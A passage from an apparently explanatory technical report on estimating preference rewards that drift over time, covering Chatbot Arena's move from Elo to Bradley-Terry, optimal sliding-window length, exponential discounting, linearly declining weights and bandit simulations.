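Here $x$ is an estimate of A's rating from a single game. It is right on average but extremely noisy, because when the players are evenly matched it is 347 points too high or too low. Each update keeps a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the old rating and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the new estimate, which is the same as discounting with $\gamma = 1-\lambda$. A result's weight falls to 37% of its original value after about $1/\lambda$ games, which measures the rating's memory. The effective sample size is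 $(2-\lambda)/\lambda$, about twice that number of games.

| At $p = 0.5$ | Memory (games) | Effective sample size | Standard deviation (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, $K = 4$ | 174 | 346 | 19 |
| Elo, $K = 32$ | 22 | 42 | 53 |
| Pooled fit of 7,007 votes | all | 7,007 | 4 |

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, derives the same figures another way. He shows that, with a logistic expected score, each Elo update is a small gradient-ascent step on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the latest game. The memory is then $4s/K$ games and the long-run variance is $sK/2$, where $s$ is the 174 points. In 200 simulations of 30 players with fixed skill, the variance was 1,762 when $K$ averaged 20, against a predicted 1,740. With $K = 60$ it was 5,807, against a predicted 5,220, so the formula underestimates the variance when $K$ is large.

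When a player mostly meets much weaker opponents, their Elo rating lags more but is no noisier. If A wins 90% of its games, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and the memory at $K = 4$ grows from 174 games to about 480. Each game carries less information, but the longer memory almost exactly offsets this, so the rating's standard deviation stays at 19 points.

The memory is measured in games, so its length in days depends on how often a player plays. At $K = 4$ the memory is 174 games, which is less than a day for a language model that receives 250 votes a day and more than two weeks for one that receives ten. National football teams play far less often, and when Szczecinski applied his method to six years of the FIFA men's ranking, he found that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not yet converged.

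Noise also exaggerates the differences between players, because those at the top of a noisy ranking are there partly through luck. In Szczecinski's simulations, predictions were best when he divided the rating gaps by about 1.45 with $K = 60$, and by 1.13 with steps averaging 20. A reward fitted to a short window should be exaggerated in the same way, unless a penalty on large values has already shrunk it.

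### Chatbot Arena's move from Elo to Bradley-Terry

LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 with online Elo ratings. The default step in its notebook was $K = 4$, according to *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024). In December 2023 LMSYS replaced Elo with a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, explaining that the ratings had varied considerably from the start. It had tried to find a $K$ that kept ratings stable and still let new models climb quickly, but these goals conflict. If a new model's rating starts 200 points too low and $K = 4$, it is still about 11 points too low after 500 games. A larger $K$ would fix this sooner but make every established model's rating noisier.

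LMSYS first addressed the problem by running Elo on the votes in 1,000 random orders and combining the results. The last few hundred votes dominate a single run, but over many random orders every vote is equally likely to come late, so all votes have the same average weight. This made the scores stable, and it meant that LMSYS was already pooling the votes indirectly rather than weighting recent ones more. When it later compared this method with direct pooling, the average ratings were very similar and the rankings almost the same. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) studies another way to average out the noise, by skipping an initial stretch of games and then taking the mean of a player's ratings over time.

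LMSYS had computed its confidence intervals from the spread of the 1,000 runs and later judged them too wide, since they were in effect intervals for a single Elo run. By the formulas above, one run at $K = 4$ has a 95% interval of about ±37 points for a model with many votes, and collecting more votes does not narrow it. The interval for a pooled fit does narrow with more votes. It is about ±20 points for OpenHermes-2.5 with 1,180 votes, ±8 for GPT-4-Turbo with 7,007 and ±5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 with 15,974. These are slight underestimates, because they treat the opponents' ratings as known and the games as even. LMSYS also reported wider intervals for new models with few votes.

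The difference in variance between the two estimators was large enough to affect the ranking. Claude-2.1 had a rating of 1118 from 5,929 votes, and Starling-LM-7B had 1083 from 2,250. In a pooled fit, the standard error of the gap between them is about 9 points, so the 35-point lead is roughly four standard errors. With two single-run Elo ratings at $K = 4$, the standard error would be 26 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

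LMSYS gave two more reasons against using Elo. Elo lets chess federations update ratings game by game without a central record, but LMSYS had the complete record. Elo also suits chess because players' strength changes, whereas most of the models were static, although the LMSYS post noted that companies could change hosted models without notice.

The pooled fit assumes that the order of the games doesn't matter. This requires stable voters as well as fixed models, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Arena's public as large and changing. LMSYS accepted the assumption to reduce noise substantially, which was probably a good trade for models with thousands of votes each.

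Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the choice similarly in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. The online score adapts when the data change but never converges, while the pooled score converges to the true value, if one exists, but does not adapt. They used the online score to rank models, players and target phrases together, and the pooled score to rank agents and their tools.

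### How Arena computes scores in 2026

The site now belongs to a separate company, Arena (formerly LMArena), which still fits a Bradley-Terry model using code it published as *Arena-Rank*. An example fit to a public set of votes gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124 with a variance of 10.9, or a standard error of 3.3 points. An earlier preview of the same model has a variance of 65.7, or a standard error of 8.1 points. At an even split of votes, these variances correspond to effective sample sizes of about 11,100 and 1,840.

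Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two changes from July 2025. Arena began computing confidence intervals directly, using a large-sample formula for weighted fits, instead of resampling the votes. It also began to weight battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that new and retired models, which have fewer votes, count fairly. Arena observed wider intervals and expected more ties as a result. If a model has 9,000 votes against one rival and 1,000 against another, giving both pairings equal total weight reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to 3,600.

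These weights do not depend on the age of a vote. They are larger for recent votes on new models and old votes on retired ones, so they could move the mean age in either direction. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses which models to pair. A change in voters' preferences would still bias the scores.

In May 2026 Arena also added terms to the fit for two biases it had found in a new source of votes. Voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with.

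Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes split evenly, the standard error is about 11 points. Arena now also reports a rank spread (the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow) next to each score.

Arena sometimes applies a cutoff date. If a model's votes come from anonymous testing before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although the model had joined those boards in June. This is a window applied to a single model, and it raises the standard error of the model's score by about 41% if half of its votes fall before the cutoff.

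## How drift rate and data volume set the best window length

Whether a cutoff like the one Arena applied to Claude Fable 5 is worth the extra noise depends on how fast opinion is moving and how many comparisons come in. If both rates are steady and known, a short calculation gives the best window length.

### The best window under steady drift

Suppose $m$ comparisons arrive each day, the reward gap changes by $v$ per day, and a single comparison has variance $s$, which is about 4 near an even split. A window of $W$ days has a mean age of $(W-1)/2$ days, or roughly $W/2$, so its bias is about $vW/2$ in size. Its variance is $s/(mW)$. The mean squared error is therefore

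$$\mathrm{MSE}(W) \approx \Big(\frac{vW}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{s}{mW}.$$

The first term grows with the square of the window and the second shrinks as the window gets longer. Their sum is smallest where the derivative, $v^2W/2 - s/(mW^2)$, equals zero, which gives

$$W^* = \Big(\frac{2s}{m v^2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

At this length the variance is $v^2W^{*2}/2$ and the squared bias is $v^2W^{*2}/4$, so the variance is twice the squared bias. Balancing the two exactly might seem more natural, but it gives a window 26% too long (the error is then only 6% above the minimum). Adding the two terms and taking the square root gives the smallest root-mean-square error that any window can reach:

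$$\mathrm{RMSE}^* \approx \frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,vW^* = \frac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big(\frac{2sv}{m}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

In the earlier example of the cautious and the blunt answer, $v$ is 0.005 and $m$ is 10, so the best window is 32 days. That window's mean squared error is 0.0185, compared with 0.022 for the last 20 days and 0.065 for the pooled estimate.

At a slower drift of 0.002 a day, an even split becomes about 67% for one response after a year, or roughly 1.5 percentage points a month. With 100 comparisons a day, $2s/(mv^2)$ is 20,000, and its cube root gives a best window of about 27 days. The table compares other windows on the last day of the year, using the exact lag of $(W-1)/2$.

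| Window (days) | Lag (days) | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.006 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 27 | 13 | −0.026 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| 90 | 44.5 | −0.089 | 0.021 | 0.091 |
| 365 (pooled) | 182 | −0.364 | 0.010 | 0.364 |

The formula for the smallest error gives 0.047 for the 27-day window, slightly more than the table's value, because it rounds the lag up by half a day. That error is a little over one percentage point of votes, while the pooled estimate puts support at 59% when it is really 67%.

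The error first falls and then rises as the window lengthens, and the same pattern appears in economics. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) used simulated data to track the drifting slope of the Phillips curve, which links inflation to economic activity. Estimates from a 40-period window were erratic, while those from a 160-period window were smooth but reached the true value long after it had changed. The 80-period window had the smallest error of the three.

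The discount factor also has an optimum. A factor of about 0.93 per day has the same lag and variance as the 27-day window. Singh (2026), in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*, derives a cube-root formula for the optimum from the sum of squared lag and noise. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) derives the same sum for exponential averages.

### How the window changes with drift and volume

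The drift rate enters the formula squared and under a cube root, so the best window is proportional to $v^{-2/3}$. Ten times the drift shortens it by a factor of 4.6. The volume enters only under the cube root, so ten times the data shortens the window by a factor of 2.2. The shorter window still holds 4.6 times as many comparisons, since each day now brings ten times as many. With $v = 0.002$, the best windows are:

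| Comparisons per day | Best window (days) | Comparisons used | RMSE of best window | RMSE of pooled year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 126 | 0.218 | 0.379 |
| 100 | 27 | 2,700 | 0.046 | 0.364 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 0.010 | 0.364 |

A developer with 10,000 comparisons a day gets the most accurate estimate from only the last six days, which leaves out more than 98% of the year's data. A higher daily volume shortens the best window, so the extra data reduces both lag and noise. Because the gain is split between the two, the root-mean-square error falls only as the cube root of the volume. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas four times as many would be enough if opinion were not moving.

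The smallest error depends on $v$ and $m$ only through their ratio $v/m$, the drift per comparison, so doubling the volume reduces the error exactly as much as halving the drift. The best number of comparisons is $(2s)^{1/3}(v/m)^{-2/3}$. A drift per comparison of 0.00002, as at 100 comparisons a day, gives about 2,700 comparisons, however many days they take to collect.

Several results from other fields agree with this form. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) consider a learner that trains on its latest $r$ data points. Noise contributes an error of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$, where $\nu$ measures how flexible the model is. Drift contributes an error of at most order $r\Delta$, where $\Delta$ limits the change from one data point to the next. The best $r$ is of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, giving an error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$,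 and these are the same powers as above. Mazzetto and Upfal add the two errors instead of their squares, which changes only the constant and would shorten the window in the example from 27 days to about 22.

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) prove in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* that if a model's parameters change smoothly, the best window grows as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of observations in the sample. Their theory holds the whole path of the parameters fixed while $T$ increases, so with ten times as many observations, the parameters change a tenth as much from one observation to the next. The best window then contains 4.6 times as many observations but covers a shorter stretch of the path. Bong and colleagues found the corresponding rule for their kernel method, in which eight times as many matches between each pair of teams halves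 the bandwidth. Their bound on the error falls as the inverse cube root of the number of matches, compared with the inverse square root for teams of constant strength (ignoring logarithms and assuming that all pairs play equally often).

No method can improve on the cube root if it knows only a limit on the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal credit this result for classification to Long (1998), and *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) proves a similar one for bandit problems. It lets the true reward parameters change by a limited total amount over $T$ rounds, called the variation budget $B$. The best window is proportional to $(T/B)^{2/3}$, and $B/T$ is the average drift per round, so the power is again two thirds. The proof of the lower limit uses an environment that redraws its parameters at regular intervals, with differences so small that the player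 needs about a whole interval to detect them, by which time the parameters have changed again. Sliding windows come within logarithmic factors of this limit.

A fitted trend can still be more accurate than the best window if the drift is constant. In the running example, a straight line fitted to the whole year estimates the last day's gap with an error of 0.021, less than half the best window's error.

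Opinion may also change randomly instead of drifting steadily. Suppose the gap takes an independent random step with variance $q$ each day. The lag then adds about $qW/3$ to the mean squared error, which is proportional to $W$ instead of $W^2$, and the best window becomes $\sqrt{3s/(mq)}$. Ten times the data now shortens the window by a factor of 3.2 and reduces the root-mean-square error by a factor of only 1.8. Singh gives the equivalent square-root rule for discounting, which goes back to Widrow and colleagues in 1976.

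The best window is much shorter when opinion moves in random steps than when it drifts steadily by the same amount over a year. Suppose the typical change over a year is 0.73, as in the example, but comes from random steps. At 100 comparisons a day, the best window is 9 days, with an error of about 0.09. For the same yearly change, random steps move opinion far more in a week than steady drift does, because many of the steps later cancel out. A developer therefore can't choose the right window knowing only how far opinion moved in a year.

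The noise in each comparison matters less, because $s$ appears only under the cube root. When 95% of people prefer one response, $s$ is about 21 and the best window is 1.7 times as long as at an even split. Correlated votes also lengthen the best window, by about 43% in the earlier case of 50 people casting 20 votes each.

### When pooling is best

The mean squared error falls steadily as the window lengthens towards $W^*$, so pooling the whole record is best while it is shorter than $W^*$. At $v = 0.002$, this period lasts four months with one comparison a day and six days with 10,000 a day.

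There is another way to write this condition that does not need the daily rates. Let $D = vT$ be the total change in the gap over a record of $T$ days, and $N = mT$ the total number of comparisons. Then $T \le W^*$ is the same as

$$D \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{s}{N}}.$$

The second square root is the standard error of the pooled estimate, so pooling is best as long as opinion has moved by less than about 1.4 of these standard errors from the first day to the last. This limit shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 500 comparisons it is a change of 0.13, or three percentage points of votes. With the 36,500 comparisons in the example it is 0.015, or less than half a point.

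A drift at this limit is also too small to detect in the data. The newer half of the record would differ from the older half by 0.7 pooled standard errors on average, but the standard error of that difference is 2 pooled standard errors. A developer who finds no sign of drift therefore can't conclude that pooling is best, which makes the window hard to choose when the drift rate is unknown.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes the full record as optimal only when there is no structural break, meaning an abrupt change. In its simulations, windows of 250 to 750 observations all beat the full record. Longer windows had less variance, but forecast losses fell as the window shrank from 750 to 250, so an even shorter window might have done better. The paper's rule is stricter than necessary for gradual drift, where the full record can still be best if the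 change is small enough to do less harm than discarding data.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* measured drift on Chatbot Arena, using 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters can choose either response, call a tie, or declare both responses bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In log-odds this is about 0.004 a day, twice the drift in the example. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no measurable trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

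These figures give very different windows. At 100 votes a day, the best window for the share of "both are bad" votes is about three weeks. For the comparison between two models, the upper end of the 95% interval for drift is about 0.26 points a month, or 0.00034 a day in log-odds, which gives a best window of about three months. The best estimate of that drift is zero, which would make pooling best and supports LMSYS's choice of a pooled fit for ranking fixed models.

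The trend is an average over many pairs, though, so drifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Questions of taste or politics may also move faster than judgements about which of two models is better. People's own answers can change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained a separate model on each participant's early answers and tested it on later ones. For participants whose preferences had shifted, the models' errors grew over time in three of four settings.

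### More pooled data, more confidence

In the running example, increasing the data from one comparison a day to 10,000 leaves the pooled bias at −0.364 but cuts the standard error from 0.105 to 0.001. The width of a confidence interval reflects only the standard error, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. At one comparison a day, a 95% interval contains the present gap only about 6% of the time, and at 100 a day it practically never does. The interval is correct for the average opinion of the past year, but not for opinion today.

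This can make a developer confident about the wrong response. Suppose the gap starts the year at −0.5, so 38% of people prefer A, and rises by 0.002 a day to 0.228 at the end of the year, when 56% do. At 100 comparisons a day, the pooled estimate is about −0.136 with a standard error of 0.010, so it favours B by 13 standard errors. A language model trained on this reward would learn to give B, which most people now like less. The 27-day window gives about 0.20, which favours A by five standard errors.

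Collecting data for longer is worse than collecting more per day. A second year of data at the same rate would cut the pooled standard error to 0.007 but double the bias.

The best window has the same problem, but milder. Its bias is 0.7 standard errors by design, so a nominal 95% interval contains the present gap about 89% of the time. Widening the interval to allow for bias requires an estimate of the drift.

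### The cost of a wrong window

If a developer uses a window $c$ times as long as the best one, the squared bias is multiplied by $c^2$ and the variance by $1/c$. At the best window the variance makes up two thirds of the error and the squared bias one third, so the mean squared error is multiplied by

$$\frac{c^2 + 2/c}{3}.$$

| Window relative to the best | Mean squared error relative to the best | Root-mean-square error relative to the best |
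|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| half | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| equal | 1 | 1 |
| double | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ten times | 33 | 5.8 |

Small errors in window length raise the mean squared error only a little. In the example, any window from 20 to 36 days keeps it within 10% of the minimum. Large errors raise it much more when the window is too long than when it is too short, because squared bias grows with the square of the window length, while variance is inversely proportional to the length. Pooling the whole year uses a window 13 times the best length and gives a mean squared error about 61 times the minimum.

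If the best window length is uncertain by a large factor, a short guess is therefore safer. Singh also treats forgetting too fast as the less harmful error. If the uncertainty is instead a similar number of days in either direction, a long guess is safer. Half the best window raises the mean squared error by 42%, while one and a half times the best window, an error of the same number of days, raises it by only 19%. Very short windows also bring back the problem of unanimous votes, which the formula ignores.

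Inoue and colleagues report that forecasters usually set the window arbitrarily or from past experience, for example at ten years, even though forecasts are often quite sensitive to the choice. A fixed window can also become wrong when data volume changes, even if opinion keeps drifting at the same rate. Suppose a developer picks 27 days when people make 100 comparisons a day, and the service then grows to 10,000 a day. The error falls from 0.046 to 0.026, and almost all of the remaining error is bias. Shortening the window to six days would reduce the total error to 0.010.

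A rough guess at the drift rate is enough for the formula because the window length is proportional to $v^{-2/3}$, so it changes less than proportionally with $v$. Guessing twice the true drift makes the window 37% too short and raises the mean squared error by 19%. Guessing half the true drift makes it 59% too long and raises the error by 26%. A guess ten times too high gives about three times the minimum error, and a guess ten times too low gives about seven times the minimum.

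## Sliding windows and exponential discounting compared

Under steady drift, every window has an equally accurate discount factor, so the calculation that gives the best window also gives the best discount factor. The choice between the two methods matters when opinion jumps or wanders instead of drifting steadily, and it also affects how much data the developer has to keep.

### Matching a window with a discount factor

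By the earlier formulas, a window of $W$ steps has the same mean age and the same effective sample size as a discount factor of

$$\gamma = \frac{W-1}{W+1}.$$

Under steady drift, the two estimates therefore have the same mean squared error. In the running example (a drift of 0.002 a day and 100 comparisons a day), the 27-day window and discounting with $\gamma = 26/28$ (about 0.93) both have a root-mean-square error of 0.046. This result assumes a long record, the same volume every day and fairly small gaps.

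With $\gamma = 0.93$, exponential discounting gives the newest day 7.1% of the total weight, compared with 3.7% in the window, and gives 13.5% to comparisons too old for the window. Under steady drift, the benefit of the extra weight on new data exactly cancels the harm from including the older comparisons.

The effective sample size of a discounted estimate is about $2/(1-\gamma)$, twice the $1/(1-\gamma)$ that people often use. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2021) describes a fit with $\gamma = 0.9975$ as based on roughly the 400 most recent observations, although it is as precise as an equally weighted fit to about 800. Replacing the discount with a window of 400 steps would halve the lag and double the variance.

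### After a sudden change

Suppose the gap jumps by $D$ and then stays constant. After $k$ steps of new data, the remaining error is $D$ times the share of the total weight on comparisons from before the jump. For a sliding window, this share falls linearly with $k$. For discounting, it is $\sum_{a\ge k}\gamma^a / \sum_{a\ge 0}\gamma^a = \gamma^k$. For pooling, it is $1-k/T$, where $T$ is the length of the whole record, including the new steps.

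$$\text{window: } D\Big(1-\frac{k}{W}\Big)\ \text{until } k=W,\text{ then } 0; \qquad \text{discounting: } D\gamma^k; \qquad \text{pooling: } D\Big(1-\frac{k}{T}\Big).$$

The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the jump, for a jump that follows a year of unchanged opinion.

| Days since the jump | 27-day window | $\gamma = 0.93$ | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 99.7% |
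| 7 | 74% | 60% | 98% |
| 14 | 48% | 35% | 96% |
| 21 | 22% | 21% | 95% |
| 27 | 0% | 14% | 93% |
| 40 | 0% | 5% | 90% |

The discounted estimate is closer to the truth for the first 21 days after the jump, because it gives more weight to the newest data. After that, the window estimate is closer. For any long window and its matching discount, $\gamma^k$ is close to $e^{-2k/W}$, so the two errors are equal when about 80% of the window has passed. Once the window contains no data from before the jump, the discounted estimate still has an error of about $e^{-2}$ of the jump, or 13.5%.

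If the majority changes sides and the gap jumps from −0.5 to 0.5, the discounted estimate favours the right response from day 10, the window from day 14, and the pooled estimate only after a year.

The leftover 13.5% matters more after a larger jump. At 100 comparisons a day, both recency-weighted estimates have a standard error of 0.038. After a jump of 1, the window's bias falls below that on day 26, and the discounted estimate's bias does so on day 44. After a jump of 0.2, this happens on days 22 and 23, so a developer could hardly tell the two estimates apart.

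### When opinion follows a random walk

If the gap instead takes an independent random step with variance $q$ each day, a window's lag adds about $qW/3$ to the mean squared error. Under the matching discount, each step acts like the small jump above and leaves an error equal to its size times the weight still on older data. Because the steps are independent, their expected squared errors add up to $q\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^2) = q(W-1)^2/(4W)$, which is close to $qW/4$. Discounting therefore has about a quarter less mean squared error from lag at the same variance.

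Write $u = s/m$ for the variance of one day's reading of the gap. Adding the noise gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{window}} \approx \frac{qW}{3} + \frac{u}{W}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{discount}} \approx \frac{qW}{4} + \frac{u}{W}.$$

The smallest mean squared error is $2\sqrt{qu/3}$ for the window and $\sqrt{qu}$ for the discount. The discount's error is about 13% lower than the window's (a ratio of $\sqrt3/2$, or 0.866). A window would need a third more comparisons per day to match the discount. In the earlier case of random steps that typically add up to 0.73 in a year, at 100 comparisons a day, the best window is 9 days long and has a root-mean-square error of 0.090. The best discount factor is about 0.83 and has a root-mean-square error of 0.083.

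No other weights can improve on this, for a reason that is easiest to see one day at a time. Suppose yesterday's estimate had an error variance of $P$. Overnight the gap takes a step, so as an estimate of today's gap the old value has variance $P+q$. Today's votes give a separate reading with variance $u$. The most precise average of two independent estimates weights each by the inverse of its variance, so today's reading should get the weight

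$$K = \frac{P+q}{P+q+u}.$$

The new estimate is $1-K$ times the old one plus $K$ times the new reading, and its variance is $Ku$. Repeating this every day, $P$ and $K$ settle at constant values. Setting $P = Ku$ in the formula gives

$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{q}{u}.$$

A reading $a$ days old then has weight $K(1-K)^a$, which is discounting with $\gamma = 1-K$. There is no need to revisit older readings, since the steps after them are independent of what they measured.

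This procedure is the steady state of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. It gives the best linear estimate whatever distributions the random steps and the noise follow, and the best estimate of any kind if both are normal. Each vote is yes or no, but the average of 100 votes is approximately normally distributed.

The result predates its use in machine learning. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that Milton Friedman assumed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income with exponentially declining weights, because this seemed a plausible way to use past income. In 1960 John Muth looked for a process that would make Friedman's rule optimal, and found that a random walk observed with noise does. In QuantEcon's worked example, the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so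 $q/u$ is 0.04. The gain $K$ is 0.181 and the weights shrink by a factor of 0.819 per period, as the equation above predicts.

Muth's rule gives the best forecast at any horizon, so a developer who plans to release a model in three months should weight past rewards the same way as one who releases it tomorrow. Each day of delay only adds $q$ to the forecast's variance.

The argument also covers opinion that mostly stays constant but jumps at random times, because the formula depends only on the variance of the daily steps. A gap that jumps by 0.73 about once a year, up or down with equal chance, has the same $q$ as the example above, so the best fixed weights are again those of $\gamma \approx 0.83$, with the same average error. A method whose weights depend on the data could do better by detecting the jump and discarding earlier data.

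Discounting is not the best choice in general. *Conditions for the optimality of exponential smoothing forecast procedures* (1978) shows that Brown's popular smoothing methods give the smallest forecast error only for a limited subclass of ARIMA processes, a standard family of time-series models. Anyone who uses these methods is tacitly assuming that the real process belongs to that subclass.

This assumption is hard to check. Pollock derives in *Brief Notes on Time Series* that the period-to-period changes in a noisy random walk form a first-order moving average, meaning that each change is correlated only with its immediate neighbours. The correlation between neighbouring changes is $-u/(q+2u)$, which is −0.491 in the example. It would be −0.5 if opinion did not move at all, and a year of daily readings can't distinguish the two values because it measures the correlation only to within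 about 0.04.

Discounting can also be justified without assuming a random walk. In *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) mix a discounted log-likelihood with its expected value, then maximize the mixture to estimate the present, forecast the future and revise estimates of the past. The exponential family includes yes-or-no outcomes such as votes.

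### Linearly declining weights

If the drift is steady, the best non-negative weights fall in a straight line with age until they reach zero, so neither the window nor the discount is optimal. Moving a little weight onto a comparison raises the squared bias in proportion to the comparison's age, and raises the variance in proportion to the weight it already has. At the optimum, the sum of these two increases is the same for every comparison in use, so the weight must fall by the same amount with each unit of age.

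Let the weights be $1-a/L$ for ages up to $L$. The mean age is then about $L/3$ and the effective sample size about $3mL/4$, which gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}(L) \approx \frac{v^2L^2}{9} + \frac{4u}{3L}.$$

The best $L$ is $(6u/v^2)^{1/3}$, which is 1.44 times the length of the best window. Its mean squared error is $(8/9)^{2/3}$, or 92%, of the best window's. In the running example, the weights fall to zero over 39 days and the root-mean-square error is 0.045, compared with 0.046 for the window, a difference of about a twentieth of a percentage point of votes.

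Declining weights also do well when the drift is not steady. The error remaining $k$ days after a jump of size $D$ is about $D(1-k/L)^2$, so in the example 10% is left on day 27 and none on day 39. For long windows, the table compares the mean squared error of each method at its own best length with that of the best window.

| Method | Steady drift | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 1 | 1 |
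| Exponential discounting | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linearly declining weights | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trend fitted inside a window | keeps falling as the window grows | 1.26 |

The declining weights are within 3% of the best possible fixed weights for a random walk, and they reach exactly zero, like a window's weights. They seem a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know how opinion changes, although the gains over a plain window are modest.

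### Fitting a trend inside the window

A straight line fitted to the window has no lag under steady drift, but its variance on the newest day is about four times that of a plain average. In the middle of the window, where the line is most precise, its variance is $u/W$, the same as for a plain average. The estimate for the newest day adds about $W/2$ times the fitted slope to the middle value. The slope has a variance of about $12u/W^3$, so this adds about $(W/2)^2 \cdot 12u/W^3 = 3u/W$. The exact ratio of the two variances on the newest day is $2(2W-1)/(W+1)$, which is about 3.8 for a 27-day window.

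The developer can use a longer window to bring the variance back down. A trend fitted to 108 days is about as precise as a plain average of 27. To be more accurate than the best plain window, the trend must cover more than $8/3$ times as many days, or 72 in the example, so fitting one helps only if the drift has been constant for at least that long.

The penalty for getting this wrong is large. After a jump, a line fitted to a window in which a fraction $x = k/W$ of the data is new has an error of about

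$$D(1-x)(1-3x).$$

The estimate is right when a third of the window has passed since the jump, but then it overshoots, because the fitted line extends the jump as if it were a continuing trend. The overshoot peaks at a third of $D$ after two thirds of the window. With a 108-day window and a jump from −0.5 to 0.5, the estimated gap reaches 0.83 on day 72, which implies that 70% of people prefer the response when the true share is 62%. Under a random walk, the best trend fit has a mean squared error 26% higher than the best plain window, because it projects movements that have no tendency to continue.

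### Simulations on bandit problems

The first direct comparisons of sliding windows and discounting for changing rewards came from bandit research, where the usual measure is regret, the reward a player loses by not always picking the currently best option.

Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds with three options that paid out with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the third option's probability was 0.9. They compared rules based on a window, a discount and the pooled average, plus a randomized rule designed for changing environments. The discount did almost as well as the window, and both wasted far less time after the changes than the other two rules.

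The pooled rule reacted quickly when the third option improved, because it had rarely tried that option and so had few old results to outweigh. It was very slow to switch back after the option got worse again. In another simulation, where the payoff of one of two options rose and fell in a smooth cycle, the window and the discount performed almost identically.

*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) also compares the two methods for payoffs that depend on features of each option. In one simulation, the true parameters jumped three times in 6,000 rounds, and both methods followed them with some delay. In another, the parameters moved gradually for 3,000 rounds and then stayed still, and both methods tracked them closely.

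A competing change-detection method found the first jump in 95% of 100 runs, the second in none and the third in 6%. It did better with less noise. Russac and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 features taken from online advertising data, in which 60% of the coefficients changed sign at round 4,000. Pooling did better before that round and much worse afterwards.

Russac et al. (2020) used the three-jump problem with yes-or-no rewards, which are closer to preference data. Over 500 runs, the logistic fits with a window and with a discount had the lowest regret. They also tested each method on real patient records, where it had to pick the patient with diabetes out of two. When they swapped the labels halfway through 2,000 rounds, the windowed and discounted fits recovered much faster than the pooled one.

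These results show that forgetting helps after large changes, but they are weak evidence on which form of forgetting is better, because the settings were not matched in the sense used here. In the three-jump problem of 2019, the formulas for the settings give a window of about 170 rounds and a discount with the variance of a 340-round window. Garivier and Moulines had the opposite mismatch, with a window of about 1,200 rounds and a discount equivalent to a window of about 800. Regret also counts only wrong choices, so two estimates with different errors give the same regret as long as they favour the same option.

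In theory, the window has a slight advantage when changes are abrupt. Garivier and Moulines proved upper limits on the number of wrong choices for both methods, and the window's limit is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds. The proof for discounting allows time after each change for the leftover bias to become small. In the 2020 analysis, this takes $\log(1/(1-\gamma))/(1-\gamma)$ steps, about 37 at $\gamma = 0.93$, compared with 27 for the matching window. A smaller upper limit doesn't mean the actual regret is smaller, and the simulations found hardly any difference.

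### Storage and computation

For a fixed list of responses, a Bradley-Terry fit needs only the weighted number of wins in each pairing. With discounting, a developer multiplies all the counts by $\gamma$ each day and adds the new votes, so one running total per pairing and direction is enough. A window requires separate daily totals for the last $W$ days, because the developer has to subtract the oldest day when it drops out. Garivier and Moulines similarly note that, for bandits, both rules need the same order of computing time, but the window must store its last $W$ plays. Russac, Vernade and Cappé's discounted linear regression also needs no stored history.

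The saving disappears for a neural reward model, because its loss depends on how the current parameters score each comparison, so no running total can replace the data. The window then takes less compute, since the developer trains on only $W$ days of comparisons. A discounted fit uses the whole record in principle, but the developer can cut it off where the weights become negligible. At $\gamma = 0.93$, data older than 81 days have only 0.25% of the total weight. With that cutoff, the discounted fit still uses three times as many comparisons as a window with the same effective sample size.

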